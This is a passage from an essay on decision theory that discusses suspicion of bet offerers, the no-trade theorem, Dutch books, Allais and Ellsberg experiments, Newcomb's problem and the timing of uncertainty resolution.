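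These are the stakes in Rabin's example, where a flattening utility curve can explain the refusal only if the person would also refuse absurdly good large bets. A 10% suspicion can explain the refusal without implying that. A suspicious person who values every dollar equally would still risk $1,000 to gain $1,500, provided larger stakes don't make them more suspicious.

The bets that other people offer are disproportionately the ones they expect to win, a problem economists call adverse selection. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, argues that the founders of subjective probability understood this problem. Ramsey, who wanted to measure beliefs by the odds at which people would bet, warned that proposing a bet might change the person's opinion. Morris also quotes a textbook in which someone tells a room full of meteorologists that the probability of rain tomorrow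 is 0.95. They all rush over to bet, which gives the speaker reason to reconsider that estimate.

Morris analyses bets in which both sides have private information. In one example, two people consider an even-money bet on an election. One, the optimist, initially gives the Republican a 3/4 chance of winning, and the other gives a 1/4 chance. Each then receives a private signal between 0 and 1, and high signals are more likely if the Republican is going to win. If the optimist ignored what the opponent's acceptance reveals, they should bet on the Republican after any signal above 1/4. But the opponent will accept only after a signal of 1/2 or less, which is evidence against the Republican. Given this, the optimist should accept the bet only after a signal of at least 1/2. If their initial odds had differed by a factor of four or less, the two would never have bet.

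The optimist and the pessimist can still bet because they started with different opinions. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that under certain conditions private information gives people no reason to trade. The traders must not be fond of risk, and they must already have divided the goods and risks so that no further trade could benefit one of them without harming another. They must also agree on how to interpret any new information. It must be common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone accepts it, meaning that they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. Everyone is then indifferent between trading and not trading, and if everyone strictly dislikes risk, no trade takes place.

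The proof treats the trade as part of an earlier agreement. If the traders would all be willing to make the trade after learning certain things, and some would gain, they could have agreed in advance to make it in exactly those circumstances. That agreement would have improved on their original position, which contradicts the assumption that nobody could improve it.

Milgrom and Stokey show the reasoning at work in a small example. We can tell it as a one-dollar bet in which Ruth wins if it rains and Dan wins if it stays dry. An instrument gives one of five readings, but each of them learns only part of the result:

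| Reading | Probability with rain | Probability with dry weather | What Ruth learns | What Dan learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the reading is 3. Ruth learns that it is 3 or 4, which makes the chance of rain 2/3. Dan learns that it is 2 or 3, which makes the chance of dry weather 2/3. If they consider only their own information, both are eager to bet.

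Now suppose each of them considers what the other knows. Dan would refuse if he saw a 1, because rain would then be likely. So if Ruth had learned "1 or 2" and Dan accepted, she could infer that the reading was 2, which favours Dan, and she should refuse. She should also refuse if she saw a 5. Dan can work this out, so if he had learned "4 or 5" and Ruth accepted, he could infer that the reading was 4, which favours Ruth, and he should refuse too. The only reading on which both could accept is 3, where rain and dry weather are equally likely. Each of them seemed at first to have a 2/3 chance of winning, but learning that the other will bet reduces this to 1/2. If they dislike risk even slightly, they won't bet.

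The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. The theorem applies to arguments in which a clever bettor profits from the agent, but not directly to Yudkowsky's gambles, because there the agent stakes nothing and the offerer may be a researcher who wants data.

The best known of these is the Dutch book argument, which is roughly a money pump argument for degrees of belief instead of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines an agent's betting quotient for a claim as the amount the agent would lose if the claim were false, divided by the total stake. If a set of quotients violates the laws of probability, some combination of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side. For example, an agent with a quotient of 0.6 for rain and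 0.6 for no rain would pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, only one of which will pay a dollar. The agent spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

The argument works only if the bookmaker knows the agent's quotients but knows no more than the agent about the weather. A bookmaker with a better forecast could profit on average from an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, so losing money would no longer show that the agent is incoherent. An agent that suspects the bookmaker of knowing more also has no single quotient at which it will take either side. In the coin example, with k at 1/11, the agent would pay at most about 48 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and it wouldn't sell one for less than about 52 cents. It declines to bet at prices in between, although it considers the coin fair.

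*Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the argument fails if we take it literally, since people can always refuse a bet. It proposes treating every decision as a forced choice between sets of bets from an imaginary bookmaker who charges no fee. The agent can then no longer refuse, but the bookmaker could still use superior knowledge to choose the bets unless we also rule that out.

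### Can a tester remove the doubt?

Defenders of the usual verdict on Allais's pattern can similarly stipulate that 33/34 is the agent's own estimate of its chance of receiving the $27,000, including every possibility of cheating, and that the $24,000 is certain. The contradiction then returns. This reply works if the question is whether the theory rules anything out, but it doesn't explain why people answered as they did, because they may not have believed the stated odds. A commenter under *The Allais Paradox* made a similar point, writing that naive subjects are naive "only to pure math not to real life".

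An experimenter could instead use a randomising device that somebody else controls. In a regulated casino, the experimenter could offer people a choice between $55 in cash and two roulette bets, $30 on red and $30 on black. On a wheel with 38 pockets, two of them green, the bets return $60 with a probability of 18/19 and nothing otherwise. Other combinations of bets could give the lower odds for the second question. If people choose the Allais pattern because they distrust the experimenter's dice, most of them should stop choosing it here.

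An easier test would multiply the chances of winning in both 1A and 1B by 0.99. Neither option would then be a promise, so h would cancel from both questions, and an expected-utility maximiser that merely trusts promises more than dice should choose the same letter twice. The threshold in the first question would hardly move for Buchak's agent with the risk function p/(2 − p) or for the suspicious agent with weights of 0.7, so both could still show the pattern. The test can therefore rule out greater trust in promises than in dice, but not the suspicion that the 0.7 weights represent.

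Another common reply is that people who volunteer for experiments usually trust the experimenter. Many psychology studies depend on deceiving their subjects, which would be difficult if most people arrived expecting a trick. Kahneman and Tversky also found large Allais effects with hypothetical prizes, which nobody can be cheated out of. Huck and Müller similarly found that paying small prizes for real made little difference. Still, people may answer hypothetical questions with habits they learned from real offers.

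Conlisk greatly reduced the Allais pattern by splitting the gambles into stages, although he gave people no new reason to trust him. This result is still consistent with distrust, because in stages both questions lead to a choice between a sure prize and a further gamble, so someone who trusts promises more than dice should answer them alike. It is harder to explain the reverse pattern, in which people take the riskier option when the safer one is certain and then switch to the safer one in the second question. An agent that discounts gambles but not promises will never do this, yet in some of the experiments with moderate odds and small real prizes, the reverse pattern was far more common than Allais's.

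### Experiments on who fills the urn

Ellsberg's urn makes it easier to vary the reasons for suspicion, because an experimenter can change who fills it and why. Dominiak and Duersch did this with 169 people at the University of Heidelberg. In two of their three treatments, some participants filled urns and others bet on them, earning €4 for each winning bet. A "benevolent" filler received as much as the bettor won. A "malevolent" filler started with €12 and lost whatever the bettor won. In the standard treatment, the experimenter filled the urn without saying how.

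| Who filled the urn | Bettors | Chose Ellsberg's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent participant | 31 | 22.6% |
| Malevolent participant | 33 | 48.5% |
| Experimenter | 40 | 57.5% |

The bettors received the same information about the number of balls each time, so if they had simply disliked unknown odds, whatever anyone's motives, the results would have been similar throughout. The two higher percentages differ significantly from the benevolent one, but not from each other. Dominiak and Duersch take this to suggest that people in the usual experiment see the experimenter as an opponent.

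The groups were small, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people view the experimenter and a malevolent filler in the same way. Besides removing suspicion, the benevolent treatment gave bettors a new reason to pick a colour, because a filler who picked the same one would improve the odds for both of them. Many fillers tried to coordinate by using only one of the two colours, though the pairs mostly failed to agree on which. And 45.5% of bettors facing a malevolent filler still bet on one of the unknown colours, even though the filler could exploit that choice.

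The later journal article, *Interactive Ellsberg tasks* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2019), draws the more modest conclusion that at least a quarter of people see the situation as interactive, while others behave as theories of ambiguity aversion predict.

Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, tested whether people are less wary when the person filling an urn has no stake in the result. They compared four ways of filling it, using 233 students. In one group, the experimenter filled the urn. In another, randomly chosen participants filled it without knowing what it was for, and then went home. In the remaining groups, the contents depended on numbers drawn from envelopes or on the decimals of temperatures in distant cities. Ambiguity aversion did not differ significantly between the groups.

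This counts against the idea that suspicion of the experimenter produces most of the effect. But Li and colleagues let everyone choose their own winning colour, a standard precaution that stops the experimenter from leaving that colour out. The precaution doesn't remove suspicion completely, since an experimenter could guess which colours people tend to like, but it may have left little distrust for the different methods to remove. When someone with no view about the colours would put the unknown chance at 50%, people valued it like a known chance of about 46% if the experimenter had filled the urn, and 49% if it depended on the temperatures.

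Distrust can't explain another result in the same study. When the urn could contain ten colours and the student won on only one, the bet should have been worth about as much as a known 10% chance of winning. On average, students valued it like a known chance of between 23% and 26%. A student who suspected the experimenter of rigging the urn should have valued it at less than 10%. Some of the overvaluation may be careless answering, because the options on the list ran from 2% to 40%.

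Some people also avoid unknown odds when accepting them would improve their chance of winning. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) reports an experiment with 708 people, representative of the US population, in which 55% preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that gave a larger chance of winning whatever the urn contained. Suspicion about the contents therefore can't explain their choice, and the design suggests that misunderstanding was not the main reason. Distrust could explain it only if people doubted the rules of the experiment themselves.

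## What a trusted perfect predictor adds to a choice between bets

Someone who expects the urn to be short of whichever colour they pick believes that the offerer can predict their choice and will use the prediction against them. Decision theorists separate these two beliefs using a fictional offerer called Omega. *Newcomb's Problem*, part of an introductory series on LessWrong, describes Omega as "unquestionably honest" and able to predict perfectly. A commenter under *Why Bayesians should two-box in a one-shot*, an essay on the same forum, explains the name as shorthand for "please accept this part of the thought experiment as a premise".

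There are three premises to accept:

- Omega tells the truth about the terms of the bet.
- Omega predicts the agent's choice correctly.
- Omega has no hidden aim, such as keeping its money or teaching the agent a lesson.

Because Omega is honest and has no hidden aim, its offers don't raise the suspicions that an ordinary offerer's would. An agent that believes the terms has no reason to discount a promised prize, and if Omega doesn't care who wins, its offering a bet doesn't suggest that the bet is a bad one. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* removes a few more distractions. Any box the agent leaves behind burns up, so nobody else can collect it. Omega adds a dollar's worth of clean electricity to the world economy for every dollar it uses, so the agent needn't worry about whose money it is taking. Omega also never plays twice with the same person.

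Even if Omega is honest and means no harm, its ability to predict correctly creates a new difficulty. If Omega has already set aside a prize for people it expects to choose 1A, then choosing 1A is evidence that the prize is there. The agent has to decide whether this evidence should count in favour of choosing 1A.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Omega has already predicted the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this but doesn't know what Omega predicted.

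Nozick set out an argument for each choice. The expected-utility argument for taking only the opaque box is that an agent who does so will almost certainly find $1 million in it, because Omega will have foreseen the choice, while an agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly get only $1,000.

The dominance argument starts from the fact that the million is already in the box or it isn't. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. The agent is $1,000 better off either way, so it should take both.

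*Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) printed Nozick's reply to letters from readers of *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Five recommended cheating, and 17 thought that the conditions or the predictor were impossible. Many one-boxers assumed that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick pointed out that someone who accepts the dominance argument fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best.

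### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each of these arguments goes with a general theory of how to value an act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already published the first, now called evidential decision theory, in 1965. It values an act by the outcomes to expect on learning that it was done. If P(s | a) is the probability of state s given act a, and u(a, s) is the utility of the result, then the value of the act is the sum over all states of

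P(s | a) × u(a, s).

Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about. If we choose states that the act can't influence, such as what is already in the box, its value is the sum of

P(s) × u(a, s).

The two formulas differ only in whether the act counts as evidence about the state. With dice and lottery tickets, the act gives no such evidence, so the formulas agree.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines evidential and causal decision theory within one model of how people come to act. In evidential decision theory, an act is evaluated by the average utility of the people who in fact choose it, and in causal decision theory by the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone choose it. To calculate the causal average, we delete the equation that normally determines people's choices and leave the rest of the model unchanged.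 Agents make both calculations using their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the world.

We can apply this to Newcomb's problem by imagining a population in which half the people have a one-boxing character and half a two-boxing character. Omega predicts by reading a person's character, and 90% of people act in character. The average winnings are:

| Choice | Among people who make it | If everyone had to make it |
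|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $501,000 |

An evidential decision theorist compares the numbers in the middle column and takes one box. A causal decision theorist compares those in the last column and takes both, because forcing people to choose differently after Omega has filled the boxes doesn't change what is inside.

Nozick gives an example of why we might distrust the middle column. A man knows that his father was one of two people. One died in his thirties of a genetic disease that will also kill any child of his, and the other didn't carry the gene. The gene also makes people tend to be scholarly. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, but choosing academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for this reason, since the choice can't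 change who his father was.

A weakness of this example is that the man already knows that academic life appeals to him, so he may learn nothing more about his genes by choosing it. If so, evidential decision theory also recommends becoming an academic. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) excludes this possibility from Newcomb's problem by requiring that nothing the agent knows while deliberating, including any early inclination, affects how likely the prediction is to match the final choice. Nozick himself warned that a parallel case can't settle a hard one unless we can explain why the hard one is less clear.

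One-boxers also argue, more bluntly, that they end up with more money. In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a one-boxer asks, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" The two-boxer answers that Omega has chosen to reward people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to do anything about that.

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without defining good performance. Sjölander measures a theory by how people would do on average if education or policy made them all follow it. By that measure, and under certain assumptions, the best theory is what Sjölander calls personal decision theory, on which agents choose the act they estimate would turn out best for them personally. In Newcomb's problem, I expect the timing of the education to matter a great deal. Teaching people before Omega examines them to take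 one box could make them millionaires, but teaching them afterwards would cost each of them $1,000.

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but reject the dominance principle that two-boxers usually rely on. They offer counterexamples to it and argue instead from a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

### How much accuracy and trust one-boxing needs

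Suppose that Omega is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes, and that every dollar counts equally. By evidential reasoning, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth

p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000.

One box is better if p × $2,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, which requires p to be above 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. Many of Gardner's readers found the same figure, and Nozick pointed out that it would change if utility were not proportional to money. If utility is the square root of the amount won, the threshold rises only to about 0.508.

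Now suppose that the agent isn't sure about the terms. It can see the $1,000, but it thinks that the story about the million is true only with probability t, and that otherwise the opaque box is empty. Taking one box is then worth t × p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + t × (1 − p) × $1,000,000. One box is better if

t × (2p − 1) > 0.001.

| Trust in the terms | Accuracy above which one box is better |
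|---|---|
| 100% | 50.05% |
| 10% | 50.5% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 0.2% | 75% |
| 0.1% | none (100% only breaks even) |

With a perfect predictor, an evidential decision theorist should leave the $1,000 behind if their trust in the story is above 0.1%. Even someone 99.8% sure that it is a hoax should do so. Distrust matters far less here than in Yudkowsky's gambles, because the million is a thousand times larger than the sum at risk. The threshold stays the same if the opaque box might contain a million for some unrelated reason when the story is false, because that possibility adds the same amount to both choices.

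Schwarz observes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that people face Newcomb's problem as long as they believe someone has predicted their choice, so the problem doesn't need a real predictor either.

Two-boxers need much more trust. Suppose there is a probability c that Omega is cheating with a hidden mechanism that removes the million if the agent reaches for both boxes. The choice would then affect the contents, so even a causal decision theorist has to consider this. One-boxing gains an expected $1,000,000 × c and gives up the visible $1,000, so it is better if c is above 0.001. A causal decision theorist should therefore take both boxes only if they are at least 99.9% sure that their choice won't affect the contents.

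A long record of correct predictions makes it harder to believe that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, because a trick would produce the same record. *Why Bayesians should two-box in a one-shot* argues that we have far more evidence against the future affecting the past than we could ever have for Omega's infallibility. That is a good reason to dismiss backwards causation, but not to dismiss a trick, and one commenter asks how probable it is that Omega changes the contents at the last moment. The stipulation that Omega is honest matters most here, because it helps the two-boxer by ruling out such a trick.

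### The same utility function, different probabilities

One of Gardner's correspondents, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers simply have different utility curves for money. Nozick replied that they need not differ in any of their choices between ordinary gambles, and those choices are how we measure utility. Two people who value every dollar equally will both choose 1B and 2B and agree about every other lottery, but one may still take one box and the other both.

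A tester who tried to infer agents' utilities from their choices in Newcomb's problem would get absurd results. If the tester uses evidential probabilities and the predictor is perfect, one-boxing yields a sure $1 million and two-boxing a sure $1,000, so two-boxing conflicts with every utility function on which more money is better. If the tester uses causal probabilities, two-boxing is the same gamble as one-boxing with $1,000 added to every prize, so one-boxing conflicts with all of those utility functions instead. The choice reveals how the agent uses evidence, and we have to know that before we can learn anything about its values.

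Savage's version of expected utility theory might seem to offer a neutral answer. It describes a decision by a table of acts and states, and gives each state one probability, whatever the agent does. But we can draw up the table for Newcomb's problem in two ways:

| Choice | Million in the box | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
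| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the states are the contents of the box, taking both boxes is better in every state. If the states are whether Omega is right or wrong, neither choice dominates, and one-boxing has the higher expected utility as long as Omega is accurate enough.

Requiring the states to be independent of the acts doesn't tell us which table to use, because "independent" can mean causally or statistically independent. The contents of the box are causally independent of the choice but statistically linked to it. Whether Omega is right is statistically independent of the choice, since it has the same probability either way. But it is not causally independent, because once Omega has filled the boxes, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction was right. With dice, both kinds of independence hold, so Savage's theory never has to distinguish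 them.

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, Omega controls how closely its prediction matches the choice, and the agent controls how likely it is to make each choice. In the two-boxer's game, Omega controls the prediction, and the agent chooses independently of it. These assumptions are incompatible. For example, if an agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever Omega has predicted, the prediction is independent of the choice, so Omega can't be right 90% of the time both when the agent takes one box and when it takes two.

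Neal objects that this version of the two-boxer's game leaves out Omega's skill, which is the whole point of the problem. A two-boxer can accept that the prediction correlates with the choice and deny only that the choice affects the prediction. I think Neal is right about this. The population of one-boxing and two-boxing characters produced both sides' numbers from a single consistent model.

### Does it matter whether the predictor is perfect?

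By evidential reasoning, each extra percentage point of predictor accuracy raises the expected value of one-boxing relative to two-boxing by $20,000, so the step from 99% to 100% is worth no more than the step from 60% to 61%. By causal reasoning, two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 at every level of accuracy. A commenter on *What hypotheticals in the Newcomb problem might one have to fight* therefore advises anyone who writes about a "perfect" predictor to state an error rate instead. Arif Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and that thinking so is an instance of a well-documented cognitive illusion. People who choose 1A and 2B also seem to give extra weight to the last step to certainty.

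Still, the limiting case has attracted attention of its own, including in *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (Hubin and Ross, 1985), because it seems to make the dominance argument depend on results that can't happen. If a wrong prediction is impossible, nobody can get $0 or $1,001,000. The only possible results are $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

The two-boxer can reply that a prediction may be certain to be right even though it would have been wrong if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a friend guesses at breakfast that you will have soup for lunch, and you do. If you had eaten a sandwich, the guess would have been wrong, and becoming certain that it was right doesn't change this. Similarly, a one-boxer who collects $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and Omega would then have been wrong.

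According to *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015), the two sides disagree because two-boxers hold the prediction fixed when they imagine choosing differently, while one-boxers assume that Omega would have predicted the other choice as well. Fourny and colleagues consider both assumptions rational. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that ordinary English favours the two-boxer. If a box is empty and nothing you do can affect its contents, you would get nothing by taking it alone. But Schwarz grants that when a predictor is highly reliable, we can also give the question of what would happen if you chose differently a "backtracking" reading, in which a different choice would have meant a different past. A perfect predictor makes that reading more natural, which may be why perfection seems to matter, but this doesn't show that an agent should use the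 reading to make decisions.

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* considers an agent who is certain that a prediction of their choice is accurate. The agent may take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty. Each box contains $100 if the prediction was Lefty and $10 if it was Righty. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. A causal decision theorist is indifferent between the boxes, because their contents are always the same. Gallow asks us to imagine watching a friend make this choice when we can see inside the boxes. Whatever we see, paying extra for Lefty looks like a waste of the friend's money. Gallow argues that Lefty appeals to us because we confuse control over what we believe with control over the world. An evidential decision theorist can reply that we will see $100 in the boxes only if the friend is going to take Lefty.

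An agent whom Omega can predict perfectly still has a choice to make, though some people object that it doesn't. The agent doesn't know the prediction, and can find out what it will do only by thinking about what to do. Its reasons produce the choice, and Omega has only worked out in advance what that choice will be.

Perfection might also matter because of what it implies about Omega's method. Neal argues that a predictor using only statistical patterns and present-day technology could be accurate enough to create the conflict. In that case, Neal thinks taking both boxes is clearly rational. But Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and participants couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation.

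The possibility that you are Omega's simulation changes what causal decision theory recommends. Suppose you give probability s to being the simulation, and you care about how much the real participant wins. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to put in the million. If you are the real participant, taking one box costs you $1,000. One-boxing is better if s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, which is true when s is more than 1 in 1,001. Neal adds that if Omega runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, it may be best to choose at random.

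Neal concludes that causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of the problem. This conclusion depends on a disputed view of consciousness and on the claim that no method except simulation could predict almost perfectly. Neal acknowledges that some will think the simulation breaks the rules, since the agent's deliberation may then cause the prediction. If Neal is right, we can agree with Ahmed that the last percentage point of accuracy is unimportant in itself, and still treat a nearly perfect record as evidence that our choice might cause the box to be filled. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) also makes the answer depend on what the agent believes about the predictor's data, and favours one box if the data make the predictor almost omniscient.

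### When Omega announces its prediction

In Newcomb's problem, Omega keeps its prediction secret. In a simpler puzzle from online discussions, Omega tells you that it has predicted you will give it $5, and you then decide what to do.

Most people would like to say that they would keep their money. But then Omega would have been wrong, which the premises exclude. The puzzle isn't a contradiction, because nothing guarantees that Omega can make this announcement to everyone. Hearing a prediction can affect what people do, so an honest and perfect predictor can announce only a prediction that will still come true once the agent has heard it. What it can say depends on how the agent would react:

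| If told "you will pay" | If told "you will not pay" | What Omega can announce |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays | "You will pay" |
| Refuses | Refuses | "You will not pay" |
| Pays | Refuses | Either |
| Refuses | Pays | Neither |

Omega can't truthfully announce any prediction to the contrarian in the last row, but it can still predict what the contrarian will do if it keeps the prediction secret.

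Omega can announce that you will pay the $5 only if you would pay on hearing the announcement, so the fact that Omega is never wrong doesn't force you to pay. If it offers $10 in return, you have a good reason to pay, and Omega can safely predict that you will. If it offers nothing, you have no such reason, and someone who would refuse never hears the announcement. A predictor that wanted money could announce that people will pay $5 and collect it from anyone who pays just because it predicts they will. Stipulating that Omega has no hidden aim makes this weakness easy to overlook.

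A reliable but imperfect predictor could occasionally make the announcement to someone who then refuses. This can't happen with a perfect predictor, but that doesn't make paying $5 for nothing any more sensible. If a real person hears the announcement and keeps the money, they have learned that the speaker was not an honest and perfect predictor.

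## When a predictor responds to the agent's policy

The Omega of Newcomb's problem doesn't mind who wins. A commenter under *The Allais Paradox* imagined an Omega that wants the agent to lose, and used it to show that breaking independence can be sensible. The agent plays a or b, Omega plays c or d, and the agent's utility depends on both moves:

| | Omega plays c | Omega plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 0 | 4 |
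| Agent plays b | 4 | 1 |

Omega knows the agent's policy, the agent's plan for what to do in every situation it might face. Omega may have read the agent's source code or played against it many times. If the agent always plays a, Omega plays c and the agent gets 0. If the agent always plays b, Omega plays d and the agent gets 1. So the agent prefers b to a.

Now suppose the agent has a fair coin whose result Omega can't predict. If the agent plays a on heads and b on tails, it averages 2 against c and 2.5 against d. Omega plays c, so the coin policy is worth 2.

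Independence requires that mixing a and b with the same third option, in the same proportion, leave their order unchanged. Let the third option be b. An equal mix of b with b is b, worth 1, and an equal mix of a with b is the coin policy, worth 2. The agent therefore prefers the mix containing a even though it prefers b to a, which violates independence.

The agent can do slightly better than a fair coin. If it plays a with probability p, it averages 4 − 4p against c and 1 + 3p against d, and Omega will choose whichever is smaller. The first average falls as p rises and the second grows, so the agent does best when they are equal, at p = 3/7, where it averages 16/7, or about 2.29. Omega then gains nothing from knowing the policy.

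Randomising would also protect someone who bets on Ellsberg's urn against an opponent who predicts which colour they will choose and leaves it out of the urn. A bettor who tosses a coin to choose between black and yellow wins a third of the time whatever mix the opponent uses, because the two colours always make up 60 of the 90 balls.

### Why the penny trades fail here

The commenter then tried Yudkowsky's switch on this agent, with a trader who takes 0.1 units of utility for each offer the agent accepts. The agent's policy starts at b. The trader offers to toss a fair coin and move the policy to a if it lands heads. The agent accepts, and the coin lands heads. The trader then offers to move the policy back to b, and the agent declines.

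To see why, we need to compare whole plans, because Omega responds to the whole plan:

| Plan | Omega's reply | Average after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | d | 1 |
| Buy the toss and keep the result | c | 1.9 |
| Buy the toss, then buy b back after heads | d | 0.85 |

Switching to b after heads is still tempting, but an agent that would switch never gets the higher payoff. Omega has played c against the coin policy, so a now yields 0 and b would yield 4, which seems well worth a fee of 0.1. But an agent that switches after heads plays b however the coin lands, and Omega foresees that and plays d instead. The agent is much like someone who wants to take both of Newcomb's boxes after Omega has filled them.

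Another commenter replied that the pump fails only because Omega can't base its move on a prediction of the agent's second decision. If it could, an agent left at *a* would get 0 and would want to pay for *b*. The example's author answered that Omega does know the agent will play *a* on heads and *b* on tails, but doesn't know how the coin landed.

Both comments make sense if we distinguish knowing the agent's policy from knowing how the coin lands. An Omega that could see the coin would play c on heads and d on tails, so the agent would score 0 or 1, averaging 0.5. Since always playing b is worth 1, the agent would never buy the toss, and its preferences would no longer violate independence.

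According to the same reply, nothing like this happens in Yudkowsky's gambles. Someone choosing between $24,000 and a 33/34 chance of $27,000 has the same odds whether the offer came directly or after a preliminary round. The game against Omega therefore doesn't justify choosing 1A and 2B. At most, it shows that violating independence doesn't always expose an agent to a money pump.

### Whether independence returns for outcomes

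A different objection in the same discussion is that outcomes have utilities while policies have only expected utilities, so the axioms needn't hold for policies. We can check this by including Omega's move in the outcome, which gives four outcomes with the utilities in the original table.

Always playing a leads to a-with-c for certain, and always playing b leads to b-with-d for certain. An equal mixture of these results would give a-with-c half the time and b-with-d half the time, and would be worth 0.5. The coin policy instead gives a-with-c half the time and b-with-c the other half. It looked like a mixture of a and b only because we had left out Omega's change of move.

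Independence holds for the genuine mixture. The agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0, and also prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 1 or 0. It could obtain the genuine mixture by showing Omega the coin before Omega moves.

This redescription is easier to defend than the ones people use to reconcile the Allais pattern with expected utility, because anyone can observe Omega's move and the four utilities stay the same from one choice to the next. It also still rules out some choices, such as preferring to toss a coin in front of Omega over always playing b.

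The commenter wasn't fully satisfied with this solution, because money is not a final goal. People want it for what it lets them do in competition with others, so a preference between sums of money may be a preference between policies in some larger game. But this explanation works only if somebody in the larger game is responding to the agent's choice, and we would have to say who that is and what they know.

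### Hostile replies and the agent's own plans

Omega has to answer a mixed policy with a single move. Against a alone or b alone, it can choose the move that hurts most, but one move may not do the most damage to both. If r stands for Omega's reply, the value of playing a with probability p is

V(p) = the minimum over r of [p × u(a, r) + (1 − p) × u(b, r)].

For each reply, the expression in brackets is a straight line in p. The minimum of several straight lines is a concave function, so a mix is worth at least the average of its parts and can be worth more than either. Without a hostile reply, expected utility is a single straight line, so no mix can be worth more than both of its parts.

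The agent's own actions bend the value the other way. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe someone who may get a promotion, with a large pay rise, several years from now. If she learns the decision today, she can decide how much to save accordingly. If she has to wait, spending more today could leave her in debt later. She must choose one savings plan for both possibilities, so the value of her prospects is

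V(p) = the maximum over θ of [p × u(promotion, θ) + (1 − p) × u(no promotion, θ)],

where θ is the plan. The highest of several straight lines forms a convex function, which sags in the middle. An uncertain prospect is therefore worth at most the average of its parts, and less if no single plan suits them all.

Economists studied preferences of this kind well before the forum discussions. According to Ergin and Sarver, the models in Kreps and Porteus (1979), *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences*, and Machina (1984), *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, can both be understood as cases in which the agent acts before all the uncertainty has resolved. Machina's model is slightly more general, because the action can change how the agent ranks the options. Chew and Epstein (1989) point out that the timing of news generally matters when people value income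 for the consumption it allows, since earlier news can improve planning. According to the abstract of *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988), a lottery's utility will not equal its expected utility if people have to make consumption decisions while they wait for the result.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters applied the idea to his gambles. If people had to wait a month for the result, those who took 1A could make firm plans at once, while everyone else would have to allow for getting nothing. We can quantify this with an agent who must decide today whether to sign a lease. Its utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.96 for $24,000 and 1 for $27,000. Signing adds 0.1 if the money arrives and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't.

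| Gamble | Wait a month, don't sign | Wait a month, sign today | Learn the result before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0.960 | 1.060 | 1.060 |
| 1B | 0.971 | 1.059 | 1.068 |
| 2A | 0.326 | 0.162 | 0.360 |
| 2B | 0.330 | 0.162 | 0.363 |

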